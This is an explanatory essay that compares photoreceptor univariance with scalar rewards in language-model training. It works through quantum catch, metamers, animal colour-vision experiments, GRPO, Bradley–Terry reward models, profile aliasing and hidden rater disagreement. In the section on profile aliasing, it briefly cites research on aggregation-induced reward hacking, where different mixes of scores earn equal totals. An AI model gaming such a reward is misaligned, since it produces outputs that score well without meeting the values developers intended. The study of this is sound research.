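# Must a single scalar reward confuse distinct values, as a single photopigment confuses wavelength with intensity?

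## What does a single photopigment confuse, and what is a scalar reward?

According to the principle of univariance, the response of a photoreceptor, a light-sensitive cell at the back of the eye, varies only in size. That size depends on how many photons the cell absorbs, not on their wavelength, which is the physical property behind colour. A single receptor therefore confuses colour with brightness. A dim light at a wavelength the cell absorbs well can produce exactly the same response as a bright light at a wavelength it absorbs badly.

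A scalar reward is a single number that measures how good a learning system's output was. Companies that build AI language models want outputs that are honest, helpful and safe, among other things, but training usually combines all of these into one number per output. Two outputs can get the same number, one mostly for its honesty and the other mostly for its helpfulness. This looks like the receptor's problem, but whether it is the same depends on the details of how receptors and rewards work.

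### A rod and its photons

Human eyes have two families of photoreceptor, cones for daylight and rods for colourless vision in dim light. Rods are the simplest example of vision with a single photopigment because there is only one class of them. Each rod holds tens of millions of molecules of its photopigment, a light-absorbing protein with a derivative of vitamin A attached. The rod's response to light begins when one of these molecules absorbs a photon.

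The online textbook chapter *Photoreceptors* describes what can happen to a photon that enters a photoreceptor cell. It may pass through without meeting a pigment molecule. If it meets one, its chance of being absorbed depends on its wavelength, because the pigment absorbs some wavelengths much more readily than others. An absorbed photon has about a two-in-three chance of exciting the molecule, which starts an electrical response in the cell. That chance is the same across the visible spectrum, and each excited molecule has the same electrical effect whatever the photon's wavelength, so wavelength affects only the chance of absorption.

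Vision scientists write this as a sum over wavelengths. Leaving out a couple of constants, the version in Christenson, Mousavi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals*, is

$$Q = \int I(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad R = f(Q).$$

Here λ (lambda) is wavelength. I(λ) is the spectrum of the light, meaning how many photons arrive at each wavelength. S(λ) is the receptor's sensitivity, the relative likelihood that it absorbs a photon of that wavelength, scaled so that its peak is 1. The integral multiplies the two at every wavelength and adds up the results. The total, Q, is the quantum catch, which is the number of photons the receptor absorbs, up to a constant factor. R is the cell's response, and f is the curve that converts catch into voltage. Because f is nonlinear, doubling the catch does not double the voltage, but the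 response still depends only on Q.

Suppose 1,000 photons reach a rod at a wavelength where S is 1.0. The catch is 1,000 × 1.0 = 1,000. If 2,000 photons arrive instead at a wavelength where S is 0.5, the catch is 2,000 × 0.5 = 1,000, so the response is f(1,000) in both cases. (The numbers are illustrative. A real rod misses many photons even at its best wavelength.) A mixture of 400 photons at the first wavelength and 1,200 at the second also gives 400 + 600 = 1,000. The rod can't distinguish between any lights whose amounts at the two wavelengths, a and b, satisfy a + 0.5b = 1,000. Random variation in the count doesn't help, because the catch from each of these lights varies around 1,000 in the same way.

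Metamers are physically different lights that produce the same response in every receptor an eye has. They are very easy to find for an eye with one kind of receptor. *The Principle of Univariance*, a student exercise from Oxford University Press, simulates a cone that responds best at 550 nanometres (green) and has students find lights that match a sky-blue light of 500 nanometres at 90% of full strength. A green light at 70% matches it, and so does a yellow light of 600 nanometres at 90%.

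Changes in the response are just as ambiguous. If the catch rises from 1,000 to 1,500, the light may have become brighter, or its wavelength may have moved closer to the receptor's peak sensitivity. Schnaitmann, Pagni and Reiff (2020), in *Color vision in insects*, conclude that a visual system with a single type of photoreceptor cannot separate a light's spectrum from its intensity.

Two publications usually get the credit for the principle. In *S-potentials from colour units in the retina of fish (Cyprinidae)* (1966), Naka and Rushton recorded electrical signals from cells in the tench retina that receive input from cones. By laying coloured flashes over steady background lights, they found a stretch of the spectrum in which only one kind of cone had any effect. Within that stretch, they could match any two lights by setting their energies in a fixed ratio. The formula predicts that the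 ratio will be fixed. If the pigment is half as sensitive at one wavelength as at another, doubling the photons makes up for it at every level of brightness.

The British physiologist Rushton named the principle in a London lecture in April 1970, which the *Journal of Physiology* printed in 1972 as "Pigments and Signals in Colour Vision". In Rushton's words, "The output of a receptor depends upon its quantum catch ...", where quanta are photons. The longer passage in Today in Science History's *William Albert Hugh Rushton Quotes* applies this to rods and to each kind of cone.

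Recordings from single cells support this. In 1973 Baylor and Hodgkin, whose result *Photoreceptors* reproduces, measured the peak voltage of a turtle cone as they raised the intensity of a light, once at 644 nanometres and once at 539. The two curves had nearly the same shape. On a logarithmic scale of intensity, a shift of 1.27 units aligned them, which means that the 644-nanometre light needed only about 5.4% as many photons to produce any given voltage. If the shapes had differed, the voltage would have depended on something besides the number of photons the cone absorbed. Wu and Pak tested responses closer to the level of single photons, using very weak light, in which the voltage of a fruit fly's photoreceptor shows separate small bumps. They found that the bumps had the same average size from 400 to 600 nanometres, and that wavelength changed only how readily light produced them.

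Mollon (1982), in *Color Vision*, writes that a single class of cones is as colour-blind as the rods. People see colour only because the nervous system compares signals from different classes of cones.

### Training a language model with one number

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a user's question, it picks each word partly by chance, so it could produce many different outputs. Training changes how probable each output is. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and here the policy is the model itself.

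Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The policy produces an output, some scoring procedure gives it a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that fix its behaviour, so that well-scored outputs become more likely. The aim is the highest possible average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an output, θ stands for all the parameters together, π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y, and r(x, y) is the reward. To improve J, the algorithm needs its slope with respect to θ. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

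$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is an average over the policy's own outputs, and the algorithm can estimate it by generating a few outputs and scoring them. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, boils the whole family of methods down to a product of two factors:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

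The gradient on the right is a direction, with one entry for each model parameter, and a small step along it makes the output y more likely. A is a single number that sets the size of the step and, if negative, reverses it so that y becomes less likely.

In the simplest methods, A is the reward. Most methods instead use the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, roughly the policy's average reward for that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the output makes the estimate of the update much less noisy without changing its average direction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, generates several outputs for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

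Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that is going to lose money. The policy writes three replies, which receive rewards of 10, 10 and 4. The average is 8, so the advantages are +2, +2 and −4. (GRPO usually also divides these by the group's standard deviation.) For simplicity, assume that these are the only replies the policy can give, that each starts with a probability of one third, and that each has its own single parameter, which raises its probability relative to the others. One update with a step size of 0.5 moves the probabilities to about 42%, 42% and 16%, so the two replies with a reward of 10 become more likely by exactly the same amount.

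Real systems often include other terms, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Even so, Lambert explains that methods of the GRPO kind typically apply the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the output. If the first reply contains one brave sentence and four of padding, all five get +2. Proximal Policy Optimization, another common algorithm, uses an extra model to estimate an advantage for each token separately, but each token still gets only one number.

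### Where the number comes from

Sometimes a program can supply the reward by checking whether the answer to a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. Much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way. In February 2025, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and both wrote one. A reader can prefer one of the poems even though there is no answer key for which is better.

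So developers collect preferences. They show people two outputs to the same prompt and record which one each person picks, or they have an AI model do the picking. They then train a reward model to predict the choices. A typical reward model is a language model with a new final layer, or head, that produces one number in place of the next word. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, here as in the course page *reward model training objectives*, with r for the reward model's score:

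$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here y_w is the output that won the comparison, and y_l is the one that lost. The left side is the predicted probability that a person prefers y_w, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. When two outputs have equal scores, each is predicted to be chosen half the time. An output that leads by 1 is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2, 88% of the time. Among the business-plan replies, one that scores 10 is predicted to beat one that scores 4 more than 99% of the time, while the two that score 10 are equally likely to be preferred.

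Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a loss, −log P, and tries to lower it. The loss is about 0.31 if the model scored the winner 1 point above the loser, and about 1.31 if it scored the winner 1 point below, in which case the correction is larger. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. A reward of this kind therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards.

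Someone who compares two replies may weigh candour against tone and thoroughness, and the next person may weigh them differently, but the data record only which reply each person chose. Lambert writes that preference modelling at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function".

Lambert also points out that "value" has two meanings in this field. In reinforcement learning it is a numerical estimate of future reward, and in discussions of how AI systems should behave it is a moral principle. The comparison with the eye concerns values in the moral sense, such as honesty, helpfulness and safety.

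### The comparison

Suppose the first of the three replies to the owner of the business plan says plainly that the plan will lose money and offers little else. The second draws up a full launch schedule and mentions the flaw in passing, and the third is pleasant and vague. A careful judge scores each reply out of ten for honesty and, separately, for helpfulness. The first gets 9 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness, the second 5 and 10, and the third 3 and 2. Each reply's list of separate scores is its value profile.

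Scalarisation turns a value profile into one number, usually by a weighted sum. Give honesty a weight of 1.0 and helpfulness a weight of 0.5:

- first reply: 9 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 10
- second reply: 5 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.5 = 10
- third reply: 3 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.5 = 4

These are the rewards from the training example, and the arithmetic is the same as for the rod. The second reply's greater helpfulness, counted at half weight, makes up for its lower honesty, much as 2,000 photons at a sensitivity of 0.5 make up for 1,000 at a sensitivity of 1.0. Aliasing means that different value profiles receive the same number and so can't be told apart by it.

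Developers sometimes compute this sum explicitly, by adding the scores of several separate judges. When developers fit a reward model to people's choices, the weighing happens partly as people choose and partly during the fitting, and nobody has to write down a profile or a weight.

The baseline that training subtracts from the reward also has a counterpart in the eye. Photoreceptors adapt to steady background light, and Christenson and colleagues model this by dividing the photon catch from a light by the catch from the background. Both subtracting the baseline and dividing by the background catch turn one number into another single number.

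| In the eye | In training |
|---|---|
| Light | Output |
| Spectrum: photons at each wavelength | Value profile: a score on each value |
| Sensitivity to each wavelength | Weight on each value |
| Quantum catch | Scalar reward |
| Catch relative to the background | Advantage: reward relative to a baseline |
| Metamers | Outputs with different profiles and equal rewards |
| Brain | Learner (the policy in training) |

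An output earns a reward, and outputs with quite different value profiles would have earned the same reward. The question is whether this necessarily prevents the learner from telling which value earned the reward.

The table is only an analogy, which has to be tested before it can support the answer "yes." Some of the rows match loosely. Photons can be counted, but honesty has no agreed unit. Chemistry fixes a pigment's sensitivity, whereas the weights given to different values come from human preferences, which, as Lambert notes, can shift even while a person is working through a long series of comparisons. Also, because a reward model is a neural network, its score can depend on the text in far more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

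It is also unclear how much the learner needs to know. An animal looking for ripe fruit among green leaves can use information about wavelength itself, but the total might be enough for a policy that only has to favour better replies over worse ones.

The analogy may be weakest in the last row. A brain that gets one response from one rod has no other information, whereas a language model's update multiplies the reward by a direction that depends on the entire text of the output. In the small example above, each reply had its own parameter, so equal rewards had equal effects. A real network uses the same parameters for all its outputs. If training rewards the blunt reply, other blunt replies probably become more likely too, and if it rewards the launch schedule, other detailed plans probably do. Identical rewards can therefore change the model in quite different ways.

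## How do eyes tell wavelength from intensity, and can one pigment ever do it?

Animals that see colour usually avoid the rod's problem by having more than one kind of receptor. Suppose one receptor contains pigment A, which has the same sensitivities as the rod in the earlier example, 1.0 at a wavelength we'll call green and 0.5 at one we'll call blue. A second receptor contains pigment B, with a sensitivity of 0.4 to green and 0.8 to blue. The table gives their catches from four lights.

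| Light | Catch of A | Catch of B | B/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 green photons | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 |
| 500 green photons | 500 | 200 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 blue photons | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 |
| 400 green and 1,200 blue | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1.12 |

Pigment A can't separate the first light from the last two, but B can. Dimming a light cuts both catches by the same proportion, so the ratio B/A depends on the light's colour and not on its brightness. If green and blue are the only wavelengths around, the two catches even fix the exact amounts. With g green photons and b blue ones,

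$$A = g + 0.5b, \qquad B = 0.4g + 0.8b,$$

and only one pair of amounts satisfies both equations.

B alone is as colour-blind as A, and having both is not enough for colour vision. As Schnaitmann and colleagues stress, the nervous system still has to compare the receptors' responses. If a later nerve cell only adds the two catches, the sum has a sensitivity of 1.4 to green and 1.3 to blue, so 1,300 green photons and 1,400 blue ones both give 1,820. The sum mixes colour with brightness, just as a single receptor's response does.

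Subtracting one receptor's signal from another's is more useful. Many animals have colour-opponent neurons, which are excited by light of one wavelength and inhibited by light of another. The difference between two receptors' photon catches still grows with brightness, but models of vision often assume that a receptor's response is proportional to the logarithm of its catch. Subtracting two such responses gives the logarithm of the ratio of the catches, which stays the same when the light dims.

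### Metamers, and a use for them

Both pigments have a sensitivity of 0.8 to a third wavelength, blue-green. A light of 1,000 blue-green photons gives a catch of 800 in each receptor, and so does a mixture of 400 green photons and 800 blue ones. These lights are metamers for the two-pigment eye, and no later processing can tell them apart, because it receives the same pair of numbers from both.

A third pigment could separate this pair, but the eye would still confuse other pairs. An eye with n pigments reduces each light to n numbers, while the light can have a different intensity at every wavelength. When there are more wavelengths than pigments, there is always some combination of increases and decreases that leaves every pigment's catch unchanged. Human eyes have three kinds of cone, and a suitable mixture of red and green light looks identical to pure yellow. Christenson and colleagues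 point out that colour screens depend on this to display many colours with only three kinds of light source.

Extra pigments reduce the number of natural lights that match, but with diminishing returns. Schnaitmann and colleagues cite models in which adding receptor types beyond about five does not improve how well an eye encodes natural spectra. Narrowly tuned receptors also have noisier signals, and the extra cells and circuits use energy.

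Vision researchers use metamers in silent substitution, a method for changing a light without changing the response of a chosen receptor. In the two-pigment example, replacing 1,000 green photons with 2,000 blue ones leaves A's catch at 1,000 but raises B's from 400 to 1,600. Replacing the green photons with only 500 blue ones keeps B's catch at 400 and lowers A's to 250. If an animal reacts to the first swap, the experimenter can conclude that the reaction depends on B.

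Spitschan and Woelders (2018), in *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control*, trace such exchanges back to experiments in 1906. They use the method to study melanopsin, a pigment in some retinal nerve cells that helps control pupil size. Adding light near melanopsin's best wavelength also excites the cones, because the sensitivities overlap. In their worked example, the experimenter therefore removes some short-wavelength light until the short-wavelength cones return to their starting level, then adjusts the medium and long wavelengths until the other cones do too. The final light excites melanopsin 50% more than the background does and leaves all three kinds of cone unchanged, but it still affects the rods. Isolating one class of receptor takes at least as many independent lights as there are classes to control, so silencing the rods as well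 would need five.

Silent substitution is still limited by the eye's own sensitivities. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to bypass this limit by aiming tiny doses of laser light at individual cells to excite only the medium-wavelength cones. Their volunteers reported a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen, and colour-matching tests placed it outside the normal human range. The colour people see therefore follows the pattern of receptor responses, even when no ordinary light could produce that pattern.

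### What happens when an animal gets another receptor

Most mammals, including mice, have two cone pigments, one for short wavelengths and one for medium wavelengths. UC Santa Barbara's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) describes how Jacobs, Nathans and colleagues tested whether mice could use a third. The researchers bred female mice with the mouse's medium-wavelength gene on one X chromosome and a human long-wavelength gene on the other. Each cell in a female silences most of one X chromosome, so some cones made the mouse pigment and others made the human one. In tens of thousands of trials, the mice had to pick the odd one out of three lit panels to earn a drop of soy milk. The modified mice chose correctly 80% of the time, while normal mice were correct one third of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

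No mouse ancestor had needed circuits for this comparison, but these mice had grown up with the extra pigment. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, gave a new pigment to two adult squirrel monkeys that lacked the gene for the long-wavelength pigment and couldn't distinguish certain blue-greens and red-violets from grey. They trained both monkeys to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey dots, and varied the brightness of all the dots so that the monkeys couldn't use it as a guide. In more than a year of testing before treatment, both monkeys always failed on those hues. The researchers then injected each eye, behind the retina, with a virus carrying the human gene. About 20 weeks later both monkeys began to pass, and the improvement lasted throughout the more than two years the paper covers.

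Mancuso and colleagues also checked whether the new pigment had only made the monkeys more sensitive to red light, which would have moved the hue they confused with grey to a slightly different blue-green. They tested hues across the whole range where it could have moved, and the monkeys could distinguish all of them from grey.

The treated cones contained both their old pigment and the new one. The two pigments' absorptions add up, so each cell still has only one response, with a broader sensitivity than before. The treatment could work because only an estimated 15% to 36% of the medium-wavelength cones took up the gene, which left two kinds of cone to compare. If all of them had taken it up equally, the new pigment would not have given the monkeys a new comparison.

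It is less certain how the monkeys' brains made the comparison. The change came at about the time the new pigment reached high levels, which Mancuso and colleagues take as evidence that no rewiring was necessary. The circuits that already compared blue with yellow could have made the new comparison too. A later review, *Plasticity in perception*, regards it as unsettled whether the brain used existing pathways or recalibrated them. It is also unclear how a brain could tell which cones are which, since a cone's signal doesn't identify its type. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* offers one answer from a computer model, in which correlations between cones' responses to natural scenes are enough to determine how many classes there are and which class each cone belongs to. The paper also warns that better discrimination doesn't prove that the animals experience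 a new dimension of colour.

Some mantis shrimps have 12 types of colour receptor, but Thoen, How and colleagues (2014), in *A different form of color vision in Mantis Shrimp*, found that they discriminate colours surprisingly badly. The animals saw different colours at the ends of two optical fibres and earned food if they attacked the right one. According to Yong (2014), in *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*, they needed a difference of 15 to 25 nanometres to tell two colours apart, while a person would need about 5. Thoen and colleagues concluded that mantis shrimps do not compare receptors in the usual way, and proposed that they recognise colours from the pattern across all 12. Marshall, who led the work, suggested to Yong that the brain might hold something like a look-up table.

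Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, revised that account. They trained mantis shrimps to pick a coloured cable tie over two grey ones of varying brightness, then covered the tank with a filter of the same colour as the target. Under green light, green and grey objects both reflect mostly green, so an animal that only registered which receptor responded most strongly should have confused them. Green-trained animals still chose correctly in 76% of trials, and red-trained animals under red light in 74%, where guessing would give 33%. Blue-trained animals under blue light chose correctly in 40%, which is not clearly better than chance, but this test included only four animals and 20 trials. Wang and Marshall suggest that blue and grey were too similar under that light, or that the animals avoid blue food because blue is a mating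 signal.

Mantis shrimps probably compare some receptors, most likely in pairs within each of four rows of the eye, and also sort light more coarsely into colour categories. Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins*, also take the behavioural evidence to support both processes. These shrimps have far more channels than people but distinguish colours less finely, presumably because they compare so few of the channels with each other.

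### One pigment and several looks

A single pigment can't separate colour from brightness in one look, but it might do so in two. Suppose an animal with only pigment A can slide a coloured filter in front of its eye, and the filter passes 40% of green light and all blue light. Without the filter, 1,000 green photons and 2,000 blue photons each give a catch of 1,000. With the filter, the catch from the green light falls to 400, while the catch from the blue light stays at 1,000.

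If T(λ) is the fraction of light that a filter lets through at wavelength λ, the catch becomes

$$Q_T = \int I(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,T(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

The product S × T is equivalent to a second pigment's sensitivity. Univariance still holds for each look, and the colour information comes from comparing the two looks.

This works only if the filter absorbs some wavelengths more than others, since a grey filter that halved all light would reduce both responses to 500. The light also has to stay the same between looks. The animal has to remember the earlier response and know when the filter was in place, because otherwise a fall from 1,000 to 400 could just as well mean that the light had dimmed. Even then, two looks yield only two numbers, so there would still be metamers, as there are with real pigments: lights with different spectra that produce the same responses.

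Eyes contain filters, but these are usually fixed. Spitschan and Woelders note that the human lens shifts the effective sensitivity of every receptor behind it. Brouillon and colleagues describe how the mantis shrimp's receptors sit in stacked layers, each removing part of the light before it reaches the next, and two of the rows also have coloured filters. Earlier work estimated that filtering could cut the light caught by one of these layers by as much as 1,000-fold. Because different cells sit behind different filters, the animal gets several readings at once. A fixed filter over the whole eye adds no readings. Consistent with this, *Plasticity in perception* reports that tinted glasses can make some colours stand out more for colour-blind people but can't restore normal colour vision.

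Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish may be able to take several looks at a scene without a filter. Most appear to have a single type of photoreceptor, yet they change colour to match their surroundings. Harvard Gazette's *Clues to camouflage* (2016) describes an explanation proposed that year by the physicist Christopher Stubbs and his son Alexander. A simple lens focuses different wavelengths at different distances behind it, an effect called chromatic aberration. An animal that moved its focus back and forth could infer the wavelength from where the image was sharpest. The Stubbses built a computer model that moved a simulated retina through a series of positions and measured the contrast of test patterns at each. They also pointed to the animals' U-shaped pupils, which increase the colour blur and make the image less sharp, and would be strange to evolve unless the blur were useful.

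The optics are sound, but the method works only under demanding conditions. A uniform patch of colour has no edges, so nothing in it becomes sharper or blurrier as the focus changes. A nearby blue object and a more distant red one can also come into focus at the same setting, so an octopus would have to know an object's distance before it could infer its colour.

Most of the behavioural evidence suggests that cephalopods do not see colour. *Comparative visual ecology of cephalopods from different habitats* cites experiments by Messenger in which octopuses recognised objects by their brightness but failed every colour test, and others in which cuttlefish matched their backgrounds by intensity and not by wavelength. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* mentions a few old studies that suggested colour vision, but these did not control brightness properly and were not designed to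 test for the use of blur. Objects have edges, so an octopus that used blur should have had some chance of passing Messenger's colour tests. The blur hypothesis shows that one pigment could be enough in principle, but it remains doubtful that any octopus sees colour this way.

### Predictions for rewards

If rewards work like receptors, a second score will help only if training compares it with the first. Suppose a second judge of the business-plan replies gives honesty a weight of 0.4 and helpfulness a weight of 0.8. This judge gives the blunt reply, with 9 for honesty and 2 for helpfulness, a score of 5.2, and the launch schedule, with 5 and 10, a score of 10. The first judge had given both replies 10. But if the developers add the two judges' scores together, the learner again gets a single number, with weights of 1.4 for honesty and 1.3 for helpfulness. The blunt reply totals 15.2, and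 so would a reply with 7.7 for honesty and 3.4 for helpfulness. A reward model with several outputs could have the same problem, depending on how training uses them.

Each extra score should also remove only some of the confusions. If safety varies too, and both judges give it a weight of 0.8, a reply that gains 1 point for safety but loses 0.4 for honesty and 0.8 for helpfulness will get the same two scores as before. The blue-green light matched a mixture of green and blue in the same way.

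The filter example suggests that one score might sometimes be enough if someone varies the outputs in a known way. Suppose an experimenter deletes the sentence about the flaw from the launch schedule, which lowers its honesty from 5 to 3 and leaves its helpfulness unchanged. The reward falls from 10 to 8, and the whole drop must be due to honesty. The experimenter can conclude this only because they knew beforehand which value the deletion would affect. A policy in training also gets scores for many different outputs, but it gets no record of which values changed between them.

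## What exactly is lost when several values become one number?

The blunt reply and the launch schedule both scored 10 partly because of the weights used, and other weights would have given them different scores. Perhaps some choice of weights, or a more sophisticated rule than a weighted sum, could give every reply a different score.

Suppose there are k values. An output's value profile is then a list v = (v₁, …, v_k), and its reward is r = g(v), where g is any rule that turns the list into one number. For a weighted sum,

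$$g(v) = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_kv_k.$$

Two different profiles v and v′ are aliased when g(v) = g(v′). For example, if both weights are 1, an output with 0.9 for honesty and 0.1 for kindness gets the same total, 1.0, as one with 0.1 for honesty and 0.9 for kindness.

Different sets of scores can add up to the same total, which Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) call "profile aliasing" in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They have also observed its effects in training runs. In their example, a model solving maths problems earns one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. A correct answer that fails on format and length ([1, 0, 0]) therefore earns the same total as a wrong answer that meets only the format requirement ([0, 1, 0]) or only the length requirement ([0, 0, 1]).

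### Profiles that share a score

With two values and a weighted sum, all the profiles that share a score lie on a straight line. If the weights are equal, the line for a score of 1.0 runs from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). With three values the line becomes a plane, and with k values it becomes a flat set of k − 1 dimensions. Two profiles share a score exactly when the weighted gains from one to the other cancel the weighted losses:

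$$w_1(v_1 - v'_1) + \dots + w_k(v_k - v'_k) = 0.$$

Even with coarse scores, many different profiles have the same total. If honesty and kindness are each scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 121 possible profiles but only 21 possible totals, and 11 of the profiles total 1.0.

Doubling the weight on honesty lets the reward separate (0.9, 0.1) from (0.1, 0.9), which now score 1.9 and 1.1. But (0.5, 0.9) also scores 1.9. The new weights only change which profiles share a score. Any weights w₁ and w₂ produce such ties, because adding t × w₂ to honesty and taking t × w₁ from kindness changes the reward by w₁tw₂ − w₂tw₁, which is zero.

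Other rules for combining two scores put the pairs that receive the same reward on curves instead of straight lines. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09 for both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3). Taking the lower score gives 0.1 for both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1).

The same geometry limits what a reward model can learn from preferences. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train reward models for simulated robots whose behaviour has several hidden components, such as speed and energy use. Each label records which of two stretches of behaviour is better under one set of weights, so it constrains only one weighted combination of the components. If there are three components and every comparison uses the same weights, the labels leave two directions unconstrained, however many labels there are. Adikari and colleagues therefore vary the weights slightly between comparisons.

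### Why no continuous rule can separate every profile

A rule is continuous if a small enough change in the profile changes the reward by as little as one likes. Weighted sums, products and minimums are all continuous. Any continuous rule that combines two scores from 0 to 1 into one reward must give some different pairs of scores the same reward.

To see why, suppose one could. The reward changes continuously as the profile moves around the square, so the rewards fill an interval. Let p be a profile whose reward, c, lies strictly inside that interval. Then some profile a has a reward below c, and some profile b has one above it.

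Removing c cuts the interval in two, but a path in the square can still go from a to b around p. Along that path the reward changes continuously from below c to above c, so it must equal c at some profile other than p. Two profiles therefore share the reward c, which contradicts the assumption.

With equal weights, the point p = (0.5, 0.5) scores 1.0. Starting from (0, 0), raising honesty to 1 and then kindness to 1 takes the score from 0 to 2. The score passes 1.0 at the corner (1, 0), so that corner has the same score as p. The argument also covers more than two values, since holding all but two fixed leaves a square.

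This loss depends on scores that can take any value in a range. If a judge gives only whole numbers from 0 to 10, weights of 11 for honesty and 1 for kindness give all 121 profiles different totals. A total of 81, for instance, can only mean 7 for honesty and 4 for kindness. But one point of honesty then outweighs ten points of kindness, so kindness matters only when two outputs tie on honesty.

### Packing two numbers into one

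A discontinuous rule can give every profile its own number, even when the scores are continuous. The mathematician Georg Cantor described one in a letter to Richard Dedekind in June 1877 (Gouvêa, 2011, *Was Cantor Surprised?*). It combines two numbers by alternating their decimal digits, so the pair (0.73, 0.41) becomes 0.7431. The first and third digits give back 0.73, and the second and fourth give back 0.41.

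Dedekind replied two days later that Cantor's code left some numbers unused. Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, and because of how Cantor chose between them, certain numbers, such as 0.120101…, were not the code for any pair. Cantor wanted to match the points of a square with those of a line and have none left over, so he switched to a more complicated proof. A reward only has to give different profiles different numbers, so unused numbers are not a problem for it.

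The code can jump, though, when a value changes only slightly. With kindness at 0.50, raising honesty from 0.48 to 0.49 moves the code from 0.4580 to 0.4590. Raising honesty by another 0.01 moves the code to 0.5500, a change 91 times as large.

These jumps make the code a poor measure of how good an output is. An output with honesty 0.80 and kindness 0.00 has the code 0.8000, while one with honesty 0.79 and kindness 0.99 has the code 0.7999. A learner that maximises the code would therefore give up 0.99 of kindness to gain 0.01 of honesty.

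Averaging, which training does constantly, also corrupts the code. Outputs with profiles (0.7, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) have the codes 0.74 and 0.44. Their average, 0.59, decodes to a kindness of 0.9, although both outputs scored 0.4 for kindness.

A learner built to read the digits could still recover both scores from a single reward. Ordinary training doesn't recover them, because it uses the reward only to set the size and sign of each update.

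A single reward must confuse distinct values if it is a continuous function of them, or if the learner treats it only as an amount. A rod cell meets the first condition because its photon catch is a weighted sum of the light at each wavelength. Neither condition determines what a learner could work out by comparing many outputs and their rewards.

### What the raters' choices leave out

A reward model that learns from people's choices also loses information about how those people differ. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. If all of them are indifferent and pick at random, about 50 will choose each answer. If half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, 50 will again choose each. In both cases, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards for the two answers are about equal.

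Uneven splits are ambiguous too. A 60/40 split, which fits a reward difference of about 0.41, could come from 100 people who each lean slightly towards one answer, or from 60 who would always choose it and 40 who never would.

Real reward models can also hide disagreement among raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. After setting aside pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most disagreements came from differences in taste, such as how long a response should be, rather than mistakes.

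They then trained reward models on these judgements. One model, which predicted scores on a five-point scale, put the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters had agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Models trained on every individual judgement, instead of one combined label per pair, still often gave one response a clearly higher reward when raters were closely divided, although the formula would give such a pair nearly equal rewards.

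More anonymous pairwise comparisons would not reveal who disagrees with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that choices between pairs cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Suppose half the people in one town rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another town, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50/50 in both towns, so anonymous comparisons look identical. Yet the answer nobody ranks last is B in the first town and A in the second.

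### Preference learning as a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when choices depend on something the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater is, standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from a well-known voting rule. They call such missing information "hidden context". An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other outputs, with indifference counted as half a win. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

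Suppose five raters judge the three replies to the owner of the losing business plan. Three rank the blunt reply first, the launch schedule second and the vague reply last. The other two rank the schedule first, the vague reply second and the blunt reply last. The table compares their votes with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from fitted rewards |
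|---|---|---|
| Blunt against schedule | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt against vague | 60% | 78% |
| Schedule against vague | 100% | 82% |

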